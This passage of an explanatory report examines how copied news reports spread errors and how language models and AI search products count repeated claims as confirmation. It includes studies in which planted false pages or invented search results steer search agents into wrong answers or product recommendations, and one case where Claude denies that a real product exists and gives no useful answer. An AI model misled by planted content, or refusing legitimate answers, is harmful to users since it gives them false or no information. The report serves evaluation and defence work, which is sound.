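Mobius and colleagues studied answers to 1,974 search queries from a single hour. News facts appeared at 35.1 publishers on average and comments at 5.6. These averages include independent reporting as well as copying, and they describe one heavily covered war. Among the pages retrieved for any single query, a cited fact or comment appeared at only 1.23 publishers on average. An assistant that searches once may therefore see few of the copies and have little evidence of how widely a fact has spread or who published it first. It is more likely to accumulate copies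 when it searches repeatedly.

### The bankruptcy that happened twice

In December 2002 the *Chicago Tribune* correctly reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. The company later recovered. The article stayed in the online archive of the *Tribune*'s owner, which also published a Florida newspaper, the *Sun-Sentinel*.

At about one in the morning on Sunday, September 7, 2008, somebody opened the old article on the *Sun-Sentinel*'s website. So few people were reading at that hour that this single visit put it on the list of popular business stories, according to the newspaper's owner, whose account appears in domain-b's *Tribune blames Google for confusion over old UA report* (2008). Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for its index, found no link to the article at 1:17 but found and followed one at 1:36, according to Google's chronology in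 Cohen's *Update on United Airlines story* (2008). The article lacked the usual dateline and the page displayed the current date above it, so Google News indexed the six-year-old article as new.

On Monday morning, an employee of a small investment newsletter searched Google for "bankruptcy" and "2008". The first result was an old story about United Airlines' bankruptcy, the newsletter's president told the Associated Press (Freed, 2008, *Site posts old story on bankrupt United*). The employee thought the story was new partly because it was on a current *Sun-Sentinel* page that also mentioned a hurricane that was in the news at the time, according to *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* (Los Angeles Times, 2008). The newsletter says it posted a summary at 10:43 to Bloomberg, whose terminals bring news to traders.

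*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) puts the posting at about 10:53, when United's shares were trading at $11.85. It reports that the shares began to fall sharply at 10:57 and reached $3 at 11:00, and that Nasdaq halted trading at about 11:07.

By then the claim had passed through a newspaper archive, a list of popular stories, a search index, a newsletter and a financial news service. The error came from the missing date, not from anyone inventing anything. The newsletter's president said that its summary accurately reflected the *Tribune*'s story. The article gave United's share price as 97 cents, a clue that a careful reader could have noticed.

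A false claim spread faster in April 2025, after a White House adviser, asked about tariffs, replied that the president would decide what he would decide. WBHM's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* describes how users of the social network X turned this into a headline that the president was considering a 90-day pause. The first account to post it seems to have had about 1,100 followers. Dozens of others repeated it, and soon Reuters and the business channel CNBC reported it too. The market was rallying within about a minute of the first post.

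### A wrong year on Wikipedia

In 2009 someone added a release year of 1991 to Wikipedia's article on the Casio F-91W, a digital watch that had come out in 1989. The BBC repeated the wrong year in a 2011 article. People who checked with primary sources repeatedly got 1989. But Wikipedia's editors rely mainly on published secondary sources and normally consider the BBC reliable, so its article counted as evidence for 1991.

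The error lasted until 2019, when KSNV, an American television station, reported on it as an example of "citogenesis", or circular reporting through Wikipedia. Until then, when a reader found 1991 both on Wikipedia and at the BBC, both came from the same unsupported edit. The primary sources had given 1989 throughout, but Wikipedia's editors restored it only after KSNV's report, which they cited.

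Several newspapers together can be just as weak. In 2008 a student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. On June 21, 2010, four British newspapers used the name in articles about exotic animals living wild in Britain. The *Daily Express* and *Metro* both said that about ten of them lived in Cumbria. The shared date and number suggest that the newspapers all worked from one study, which would make them one source for the name. The name later appeared in books published by the universities of Chicago and Cambridge.

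### Why corrections miss the copies

A publisher that corrects an article changes only its own page. Suppose the agency in the bridge example sends its clients a correction from 48 million euros to 84 million. The two newspapers find the agency's story on their sites and fix it. The broadcaster also gets the notice, but it removed the agency's name from its article, so its editors may not realise which page to change. The engineering magazine and the travel site were never clients, so they don't get the notice. If the broadcaster's page stays the same, a search assistant will find two pages that say 84 million and three that say 48 million. This looks like a dispute between sources, and a majority vote still gives the wrong answer.

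Cagé and colleagues found that, excluding agency copy, only 3.4% of articles named the competitor they copied. Readers of the other articles couldn't tell which page to check for a correction, and the original publisher had no easy way to learn who needed one. Other outlets also reproduced a quarter of the French stories in under four minutes, usually before anyone could have spotted a mistake.

Copies can also bring back a claim after someone has removed it. In 2007 an editor wrote on Wikipedia that people in northern Canada often call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". Another editor deleted the statement in 2010. It returned in 2015 with a reference from 2011, which made it look better supported. In 2023 the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit.

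Conditions for correcting the United story were unusually good, because the correction went out quickly on the service that had spread the error. Bloomberg carried the airline's denial at 11:16 and its own correction at 11:29, an hour before trading resumed. The shares still closed 11.2% below the previous day's price. Carvalho and colleagues used the wider stock market, other airlines and oil to estimate what the price would have been without the false report, and found that the shares didn't return to that level until the seventh day. They tested several explanations for the slow recovery, including worries about banks in the week before Lehman Brothers failed, and found support for none. Since investors had almost certainly seen the correction, the slow recovery shows that a false report can still have effects after people stop believing it. Nasdaq also let the trades stand, so people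 who had sold at $3 bore the loss.

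## Testing whether a model counts copies as confirmation

Three copies of a false report don't necessarily mislead a search assistant that retrieves them. The assistant might detect that the texts are identical, or ignore how many pages agree. A test has to change only the copies in the prompt. It also has to rule out the possibility that the model's answer comes from its training. If a model is given three articles that put the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then answers that it is there, the articles may have had no effect.

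Metales and colleagues avoided this problem by using claims about people who don't exist, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima". They gave 80 false claims and 80 true ones to four judge models, language models that use the reports in the prompt to decide whether a claim is true. Two of them, Llama 3.2 and phi4, were small enough to run on a local computer, with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) respectively. The other two were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the false claims, so anything they accepted later was due to the reports.

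"True" and "false" refer here to a world that the researchers made up, and no model could tell the two apart. The models accepted true claims at nearly the same rates as false ones. The experiment therefore measures how easily reports persuade a model, and says nothing about how well it spots lies. The researchers varied the number of reports, their wording and the invented outlets that carried them:

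| Comparison | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|
| One report and three identical ones from three outlets | Copies persuade the model |
| Three identical reports from one outlet and from three | The outlets' names matter, apart from the repetition |
| Three identical reports and three in different words | New wording passes for new evidence |
| Three copies alone and three among seven unrelated reports | The length of the prompt matters |
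| A choice of True or False and a choice that includes Unsure | The forced choice affected the result |

Since reprints add so little evidence, a careful reader would accept a claim hardly more often after three than after one.

### Four models, four patterns

The table gives the share of false claims about invented people that each model accepted.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
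|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Five copies | 55% | 78% | 100% | 86% |
| Ten copies | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three copies among seven unrelated reports | 40% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 clearly treated copies as confirmation. When two more copies appeared alongside the first report, Llama 3.2 switched from False to True on 52 of the 80 claims and phi4 on 55. Neither model switched from True to False on any claim. These counts may exaggerate how much the models' confidence changed, because a model that has to answer True or False could reject all 80 claims at 45% confidence and accept all 80 at 55%.

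The number of outlet names explains all of the effect on Llama 3.2 and part of the effect on phi4. Llama 3.2 accepted nothing when all three copies came from one outlet. Three copies from one outlet tripled phi4's acceptance, and three names raised it further. The text was the same each time, so neither model was checking whether anyone had gathered the information separately.

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims after a single report. Copies could raise that rate very little, so the experiment can't show whether the model counts them as confirmation. For a search assistant, believing the first page it reads is at least as serious a fault as counting copies.

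Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest of the four models. The share of claims it accepted rose from 64% to 76%, which was not statistically significant because 22 claims switched to True and 12 switched the other way. But it accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. Different wording isn't evidence of separate reporting, so the model was still vulnerable to reworded copies, the hardest kind to detect.

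When Gemini 2.5 Pro could also answer Unsure, the share of claims it called True rose from 11% after one report to 59% after three copies, a far larger rise than in the forced choice. For phi4, the share rose from 33% to 96%. Unsure was a sensible answer after a single report, and both models gave it for most claims, but the copies made both models choose it less often.

Llama 3.2 and phi4 both accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Some of phi4's drop comes from answers that ran past the length limit before reaching a verdict. Without those answers, phi4 accepted 61% after ten copies, still well below the 90% it accepted after three. A control placed the three copies among seven unrelated reports, making the prompt as long as the one with ten copies. Phi4 accepted 93% in this control, so prompt length can't explain its drop. Prompt length may explain Llama 3.2's drop, since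 its acceptance fell to 40% in the same control.

Phi4 may have treated ten identical texts as suspicious. Another condition hints at this. When the three copies carried the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, acceptance fell from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although those names might have been expected to raise it. The identical wording may have seemed suspicious because three rival newsrooms rarely publish the same words by chance.

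Copies had a smaller effect on claims about real things. Metales and colleagues also tested false claims that contradicted well-known facts. Showing three copies rather than the claim alone raised acceptance from 7% to 24% for phi4, from 6% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With three different wordings, Flash's acceptance rose to 51%. Acceptance rose by similar amounts when the claims were genuine updates to facts that had changed. A model's knowledge therefore gives it some protection against false claims, but also makes it resist true news in the same way.

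### Repetition when two claims compete

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 openly available models choose between conflicting claims. Each prompt held two tables about a fictional person, building or event that differed in a single value, such as a nationality, and the model had to pick one. The researchers first measured the probability of each answer with no sources named, then attached a source to each table and measured how far the probability moved. They ran every prompt with the tables in both orders because models often favor whatever comes first.

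With one table on each side, the models tended to prefer a government agency to a newspaper and either of those to a private person or a social media user. The researchers then gave the social media side some extra support, in three different ways:

| Support for the social media claim | Average shift toward it |
|---|---|
| One user, with the table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 points |
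| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 points |

Showing the table twice reversed the preference for the government agency in all 13 models, although it added no new source. Naming a second user, who could have been an independent source, shifted the models' preferences by only 6 points when the table was not repeated. Most of the models' apparent preference for the majority was therefore a response to seeing the same text again.

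Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, one of the 13 models, was swayed here by a single source that repeated itself. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, it had accepted no claims that a single outlet repeated. The setups differ in several ways, but it probably matters a great deal that Metales and colleagues let the model reject the claim, whereas Schuster and colleagues made it choose between two equally plausible values. When nothing else separates the options, even a weak response to repetition can decide the answer.

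Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, used real web pages and real disputes, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. The data set, GroupQA, has 1,635 yes-or-no questions with about nine passages each. For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave four models up to ten passages that opposed the model's initial answer. The passages were either different documents or paraphrases of one document. Paraphrases changed the answer more often in every model:

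| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 (a lighter version) | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Different documents worked better than paraphrases when the prompt held only one or two passages, but the paraphrases overtook them as the number of passages grew. When the prompt already contained one passage on each side, all the models' answers became harder to change, and Llama 3.1 70B gave relatively more weight to different documents. The smaller models did not do so consistently.

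Text quality may explain part of the difference between how models respond to ten paraphrases and to ten different documents, so the result doesn't establish that models treat paraphrases as better evidence. Three quarters of the passages in GroupQA had a "weak" rating because they cited little data or expertise, so a set of different documents could include some that barely addressed the question. A paraphrase set repeats one passage in the clean prose of the language model that rewrote it. The models also leaned toward certain answers before they read anything, a problem that questions about invented people avoid.

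### An experiment in which copies hardly mattered

In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, a study of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) found almost no effect of copying. They put 1,900 questions about fictional events to four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The models read between one and five documents, which were exact copies of one document, paraphrases of it, or documents of different kinds about the same event, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia article. Each question had a short answer that a strong model could work out from any one of the documents.

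| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five different kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53% | 53% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70% | 66% | 67% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 72% | 72% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% | 68% | 68% | 80% |

The percentages are the share of questions answered correctly. Copies and paraphrases changed accuracy by only a few points, sometimes lowering it, while documents of different kinds raised it by 11 to 24 points. Ross and colleagues then retested Llama 3.1 8B on only the 252 questions for which no document contained the answer verbatim or nearly verbatim. Five different documents still raised its accuracy from 42% to 65%, while with five copies it was 43%.

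This seems to contradict the other experiments. The choice of models can't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.2 3B was tested both here and in the experiments of Metales and Schuster. The tasks, however, were different. Ross and colleagues gave the models no competing answer and no chance to reject the one in the documents, which was always right. A model lost points only by failing to find that answer, so it would have scored the same whether it treated five copies as five confirmations or as a single source.

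The lack of improvement also fits what Bara found when one model read the same memo many times. A model that misses the answer in a document will usually miss it in an identical copy further down the prompt, but a different document gives it another chance. Much of the gain from using five kinds of document, which Ross and colleagues credit to diversity, may simply come from the encyclopedia article that every such set includes. Models answered 70% to 85% of questions correctly when they read a single encyclopedia article, compared with 37% to 62% for a single social media post. Gemma 3 12B scored 82% with the encyclopedia article alone, slightly more than with all five kinds together, although the article was tested on a somewhat larger set of questions.

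Copies have little effect on a model's answer when it only has to repeat an uncontested fact, but they can strongly affect the answer when it has to decide what to accept as true. Developers therefore can't use accuracy on simple factual questions to judge whether an assistant is safe from copied errors.

### Copies that use up a search

In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the number of reports from the number of origins more strictly than the other studies. They built networks of linked items in which one scientific study can lead to the same claim by several paths, such as through a table and a conclusion. They compared five paths from one study with five paths from five studies, changing only the labels that identified each study. The models read the paths and gave a probability that the claim was true. In another version, a second study disagreed with the first,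 and the researchers added four more paths from the first.

| Model | One path | Five paths, one study | Five paths, five studies | Effect of four extra paths when another study disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% | +27.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% | +4.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% | +5.5 |

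Qwen3-4B gave five copies of one study nearly the same weight as five separate studies. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini did better. Their confidence fell slightly when one study appeared five times and rose when there were five studies. But both gave the copies some weight when another study contradicted the copied one. Qwen3-8B also answered "five" when asked how many separate studies supported the claim, although there was only one and its confidence had gone down. A developer who relied on this count would have misjudged how the model was using the evidence.

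The researchers also let the models explore the network as agents, with at most six steps. Adding four redundant paths made all four agents spend a larger share of their steps on a study they had already seen, with increases of 6 to 39 percentage points.

GPT-5-mini showed the most striking decline. The network contained only two studies, one for the claim and one against, so the correct verdict was "mixed". After the researchers added the extra paths, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 62 points, and the average share of the studies it reached fell by 31 points, as it would if the model missed one of the two in an additional 62% of its runs. The copies apparently caused its errors by leading it away from the other side's evidence, regardless of how much weight it gave them. Two of the other three models became more accurate, but GPT-5-mini's result suggests that copies can harm a search assistant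 before it compares any sources, by filling the results it chooses to open.

Systems with several agents can create the same problem in their shared notes. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), a study of memory in groups of language models, advises designers not to present the number of agents that stated a fact as evidence for it when the agents' sources aren't independent.

### Do newer models do better?

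Most of these experiments used models that were small or no longer new in late 2026. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models, including several recent commercial ones, on fictional scenarios. In one, the model must say which cabinet holds a binder, given an early record of its location and later messages. The researchers changed the messages in three steps. First, a messenger repeats a report. Next, instead of that repetition, a second messenger passes on the same record. Finally, the second messenger passes on a separate record. The table gives the percentage-point change in the model's choices at each step across 300 scenarios.

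| Model | Same messenger repeats the report | Second messenger, same record | Second messenger, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | +6.7 | +35.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | +8.3 | +20.0 |

GPT-5.4 came close to the ideal, almost ignoring repetition and responding strongly to a separate record. GPT-6 Sol moved the other way when a messenger repeated a report. Claude Opus 4.7 distinguished less well between repetition and new evidence, and the first two steps, which added no evidence, moved its choices by 27 points in total, as much as the separate record did.

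These results are encouraging, but the models were told which record each message passed on. A search assistant reading the five bridge pages is not told where each page got its information. The experiment therefore shows that some recent models can discount copies when the text identifies them, but not whether they can recognise copies themselves. A later section covers notes and tables that disclose a shared source.

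The models also did not use the information consistently. In another set of scenarios, Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the sources had been right before. Replacing a shared record with separate ones shifted GPT-5.4's answers by 70 points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one point. GPT-6 Sol relied almost entirely on the sources' past accuracy.

The strongest current models would probably detect three word-for-word reprints more often than Llama 3.2 did. There is less reason to expect them to detect rewrites, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was cautious about identical text but still accepted every reworded claim. Size alone may not help much. Naphade compared ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger ones tended to change their answers less in response to evidence, though size explained less than half of the variation. A model that changes its answers less will be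 less affected by copied errors, but also by independent reports that could correct it.

The models differ so much that a developer has to test the one it uses. The results above suggest that the test should include reworded reports, a rival claim and the option to answer Unsure, because each exposed effects that a simpler test would have missed. It should vary the number of copies, since comparing only one report with ten would have made phi4 look much less susceptible than it was. With eighty claims, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 11 points, so the test can detect large effects but not small ones. The test should also include reports from separate origins, as Wang and colleagues did, because otherwise a model that ignored all agreement would pass.

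### People make a similar mistake

Psychologists and economists have found the same weakness in people. In laboratory estimation tasks, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) observed correlation neglect, the habit of treating related pieces of information as if they were independent. Yousif and colleagues (2019) described an "illusion of consensus", in which several articles based on one primary source convince readers about as well as articles based on several sources.

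Later work suggests that people recognise the value of independent sources, even if they don't act on it. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch asked 465 people to imagine investigating a warehouse fire (*Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, 2025). One expert, Eric, has reported arson, and two more are available: Robert, who has read Eric's report, and Jimmy, who hasn't. Most participants wanted to hear from Jimmy. The preference weakened when both men worked for different companies from Eric and examined different evidence, which is reasonable, since Robert would then have plenty of his own evidence to contribute.

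After reading the reports, however, participants changed their estimate of arson by about the same amount whether the second opinion came from Robert or from Jimmy. The design may have contributed to this, because everyone read both reports and had to judge Jimmy's while imagining they had never seen Robert's.

Some language models similarly recognise that sources are dependent but make little use of it. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified the record each message came from. But in the scenarios that also varied the sources' past accuracy, its choices changed by less than half a point when two messages came from separate records instead of a shared one.

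## Checking AI search products against repeated false claims

In the experiments with invented claims, the researchers chose which reports the model read. In a search product, a search engine ranks the pages, the model chooses which to open, and it may already have learned an answer in training. Any of these can lead to a false answer, even if the model doesn't treat extra copies of a claim as extra evidence. Someone who sees a product repeat a false claim therefore still has to find out why.

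### How ranking decides what the model sees

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) planted false pages in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and had search agents answer questions from it. Each planted page simply asserted a wrong answer. The passage with the right answer stayed in the collection, but finding it could take more than one search. An agent could search up to four times and saw three passages per search, so three planted pages were enough to fill a list of results.

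One false page overturned 29% to 48% of the answers that four agents had previously got right, and eight reworded copies overturned 58% to 66%. Much of the damage therefore came from the first page. To see what the others added, Yang and colleagues took three agents and separated the runs that found the right passage from those that didn't:

| | One false page | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the right passage | 53–72% | 20–31% |
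| Answers overturned in those runs | 27–39% | 25–34% |
| Answers overturned in the other runs | 52–66% | 70–85% |

Once an agent had found the right passage, eight copies of a false claim misled it no more often than one copy did. Most of the harm came earlier, when the copies filled the top of the search results. The copies also shortened the search, with one agent averaging 2.49 searches per question without planted pages and 1.89 with eight. It stopped just as early when the planted pages were correct, apparently because it accepted the first passage that stated an answer.

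Repetition may also have persuaded some agents, since the last row shows that those that never saw the right passage accepted the false claim more often with eight copies than with one. The questions may also have been easier in the runs that found the passage. The models were small and about two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products, but any product that reads only the top results can miss a page in the same way.

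A single false page can mislead an AI system even if no other page copies it. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, generated a miniature web and put one credible-looking false page at the top of the search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65% to 18%, and it didn't search more extensively.

### Answers from memory and from snippets

Search agents often look for confirmation of what they already remember, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. On questions about recent events, where memory helps little, the agents searched for many more rounds. A product may therefore reject a false claim about a famous building but accept one about a bridge that opened yesterday. An audit that uses only well-known falsehoods will make the product look safer than it is.

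The error can also come from the model's memory. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed since the models were trained, such as which club a footballer plays for. They first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model, with its own web search. Then they gave Luna and six open-weight model configurations the same saved list of ten results for each question, which always included a page with the right answer.

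With the saved lists, models answered without opening any page in between 2.6% (gpt-oss-120b) and 76.0% (qwen3-8b) of attempts. Luna opened no pages in 9.9% of its attempts with those lists, but in 53.6% when it used its own search. In one of the attempts with its own search, Luna searched once, received 18 results and, without opening any, wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. A single outdated article on PayPal's own site, which Luna cited, was enough to mislead it.

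Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. This difference could arise because models open pages more often for some kinds of question, but a further test suggests that reading the page does help. The model gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the page itself, and none when the researchers put the same page in its prompt.

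A model that reads only snippets also misses most signs of copying, because the agency credit, the reporter's name and the link to a press release are mostly elsewhere on the page. Snippets can also be too short to show whether articles share a source. Two articles that share ten paragraphs are obviously related, but two snippets that say a bridge cost 48 million euros would look alike even if two reporters had each read the contract. A model that fails to recognise a reprint from snippets might have recognised it from the full pages.

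### Testing products on real falsehoods

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American public broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One was neutral, along the lines of "did this happen?", and the other was leading, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. They also collected the ordinary results from four search engines and the AI summaries that three of them show above the links.

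NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed the premise or the sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots succeeded about three quarters of the time, and the AI summaries less often, though still in a majority of cases. Google's summaries mostly succeeded, Bing's mostly failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. The three aren't strictly comparable, because Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions and Google for all but three. NPR counted an AI answer as an outright failure if it didn't challenge the claim at all, and a search as one if every relevant link on the first page of results repeated the claim. The chatbots failed outright less often than ordinary search, and the summaries failed more often.

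These results are fairly reassuring about chatbots, but they provide almost no evidence about the effect of repetition. All 15 narratives had spread on both websites and social media, so the test could not compare them with a falsehood that appeared on only one page. Half of the questions assumed the claim was true, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user could fail those without reading anything.

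When asked about a petition for the Taiwanese president's resignation, ChatGPT considered where the reported numbers came from, as a careful reader would, and noted that they seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. But Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published the story. Pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video made to look like the magazine's own.

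*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) is a NewsGuard audit that tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods, including the claim that millions of Taiwanese had signed a similar petition. The French company Mistral's chatbot replied in English that there was no credible evidence for this, but its Mandarin reply confirmed the claim "according to multiple media reports" and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Across all the chatbots, answers to neutral and leading questions repeated the falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin.

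Mistral's answer explicitly cited the number of reports as support, so it is the strongest candidate for an effect of repetition in these product tests. But switching to Mandarin increases the number of pages from state media and also reduces the number of reliable pages that contradict them. Lin and Blachez found a similar gap between subjects. The chatbots repeated 35% of the claims about Taiwan and 20% of those about the West, probably because foreign media report little local news from Taiwan. The chatbots may repeat the state's version of that news simply because no other version is available.

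Asking a chatbot about a false claim before and after a correction is published can help test whether missing information causes its errors. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, did this with its own articles and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Several errors persisted after publication. For example, two versions of Google's Gemini continued to describe a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. The lack of a published correction can't explain these persistent errors, though the chatbots may not have retrieved the correction. However, most of the 39 errors concerned images and videos. A model can mistake a fake image for a real one from its appearance alone, so these errors are weak evidence about the effect of copied text.

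*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study by the Tow Center, a journalism centre at Columbia University, tested whether AI search tools credit the right page rather than whether they repeat false claims. In February 2025, researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. The tools had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, although a Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results.

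In the Tow Center's test, some tools cited copies instead of the original articles. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of three of ten *Texas Tribune* articles, and the free version of Perplexity cited an unofficial republication of one. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article, although *USA Today* blocks ChatGPT's crawler. If a publisher blocks the crawler, a copy may be the only version the tool can access. The Tow Center didn't test whether copies lead a tool to repeat false claims, and the tools have changed since. But its results show that the outlets an answer cites are a poor guide to where the information originated.

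### Varying the number of false pages

EchoNet, a developer's benchmark of nine open-weight models, comes closer to testing repetition. According to Daily News' *EchoNet Benchmark Tests 9 Open LLMs on Spotting Misinformation in Agentic Search*, the models easily spotted an isolated lie, but their average accuracy dropped by 22 points when several fake pages repeating the same falsehood surrounded one real source. Fake pages never fooled GLM 5.2 or Qwen3.8. If those two lost no accuracy, the other seven lost an average of 28 points. The drop may come from the agreement among the fakes or from the difficulty of finding one real page among several others. Repeating the test with unrelated pages in place of the fakes would show which.

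*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how often manipulated search results lead a model to recommend something. Its framework, SearchGEO, has 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology. The researchers replaced up to three of the ten search results with invented pages that promoted a particular product or service. Among 13 models, the share of manipulated cases that ended in a recommendation ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

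Chen and colleagues also varied the number of invented pages in their tests of Gemini 3 Flash. When the pages looked like different kinds of source, such as a news site and a forum, the model recommended the product in 39% of cases with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. When the pages repeated a single institutional source, the rate stayed about the same regardless of the number of copies. Both versions displaced genuine results, so this probably doesn't explain the rise. The model seems to have responded to the apparent variety of sources, although one party had invented them all. However, a single page was enough to produce half the effect of three varied pages.

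Repetition alone swayed the models that Schuster and colleagues tested, but those models had no other evidence, while Gemini 3 Flash had at least seven genuine results. But the finding about variety comes from only one model, and from product recommendations rather than news.

The models that did well in SearchGEO used different approaches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the invented pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini, which had an error rate of 0.8%, searched little and probably relied on what it already knew. Chen and colleagues then tested both models on add-on software for an AI agent called OpenClaw, which the models presumably knew less about. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented add-on in all ten cases. Claude accepted none, but it failed to give a useful answer in all ten cases with clean results, and in eight of them it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons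 were genuine. A low error rate can therefore reflect prior knowledge or general suspicion, and neither would help a product distinguish a copied report from an independent one.

### Finding out why an answer was wrong

An auditor can start by tracing the pages behind the answer, saving the search queries, the snippets, a list of the pages the model opened and the full text of every page it cited, preferably on the same day. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to fetch the 396,670 addresses that ten models had cited and succeeded with only 58.3%. Forums and question-and-answer sites often blocked them. Of the citations they could check, 30.6% misrepresented the page or had no basis in it, so the auditor should first check that each page contains the claim.

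The next step is to find out where each page got the claim. For example, at least two local stations carry Huo's (2026) NPR article about chatbots. Michigan Public's page ends with an NPR copyright line, and the page of WGCU, a Florida station, has hidden code that gives the npr.org address as the original. An answer that cited both stations would have two links but only one origin. The auditor should record the number of links and the number of origins, along with any reliable page that appeared in the results but that the model didn't open.

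Tracing shows whether an answer rested on copies, but not whether the copies made any difference. An assistant that believes the first page it reads would have given the same answer without the others. To find out, the auditor can save the search results, run the question again and change one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Change | Result if this was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Leading question | Ask neutrally | The error becomes rarer |
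| The model's memory | Provide no search results | The error remains |
| One bad page | Keep one false page and replace its copies with unrelated pages | The error remains |
| Repetition | Make the same replacement | The error becomes rarer |
| Missing information | Add a reliable page and keep the copies | The error becomes rarer |
| Copies crowding out a reliable page | Remove the copies and let lower results move up | A reliable page appears and the error becomes rarer |

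Suppose an assistant is given the five bridge pages and answers 48 million in 18 of 20 runs. The auditor then keeps the wire story and replaces the other four pages with unrelated ones. If the assistant still answers 48 million in 17 runs, the wire story alone was enough to produce that answer. If the count drops to six, the copies made the answer more frequent. The auditor needs several runs because chatbots can give different answers to the same question. The Tow Center ran each query only once per tool and warned that a repeat would probably produce different outputs.

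The auditor should also check that the product responds to real corroboration. *LaunderBench* (2026), a set of 100 test scenarios, compares pages that share one hidden origin with a matched version in which two independent records support the claim. Some test claims should be true, because otherwise a product that rejects every claim would get a perfect score.

Rerunning a question with saved results doesn't reproduce the product exactly. Luna was more than five times as likely to skip reading when it used its own search as when Walters and colleagues supplied the results. Still, for seven of nine types of failure, the questions that Luna got wrong with its own search were also more likely to go wrong with the saved results. Reruns are useful for explaining an error, but measuring how often it happens requires testing the live product. That product may also change quickly. After NPR told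 Microsoft which questions had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them.

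## Finding copied and rewritten text

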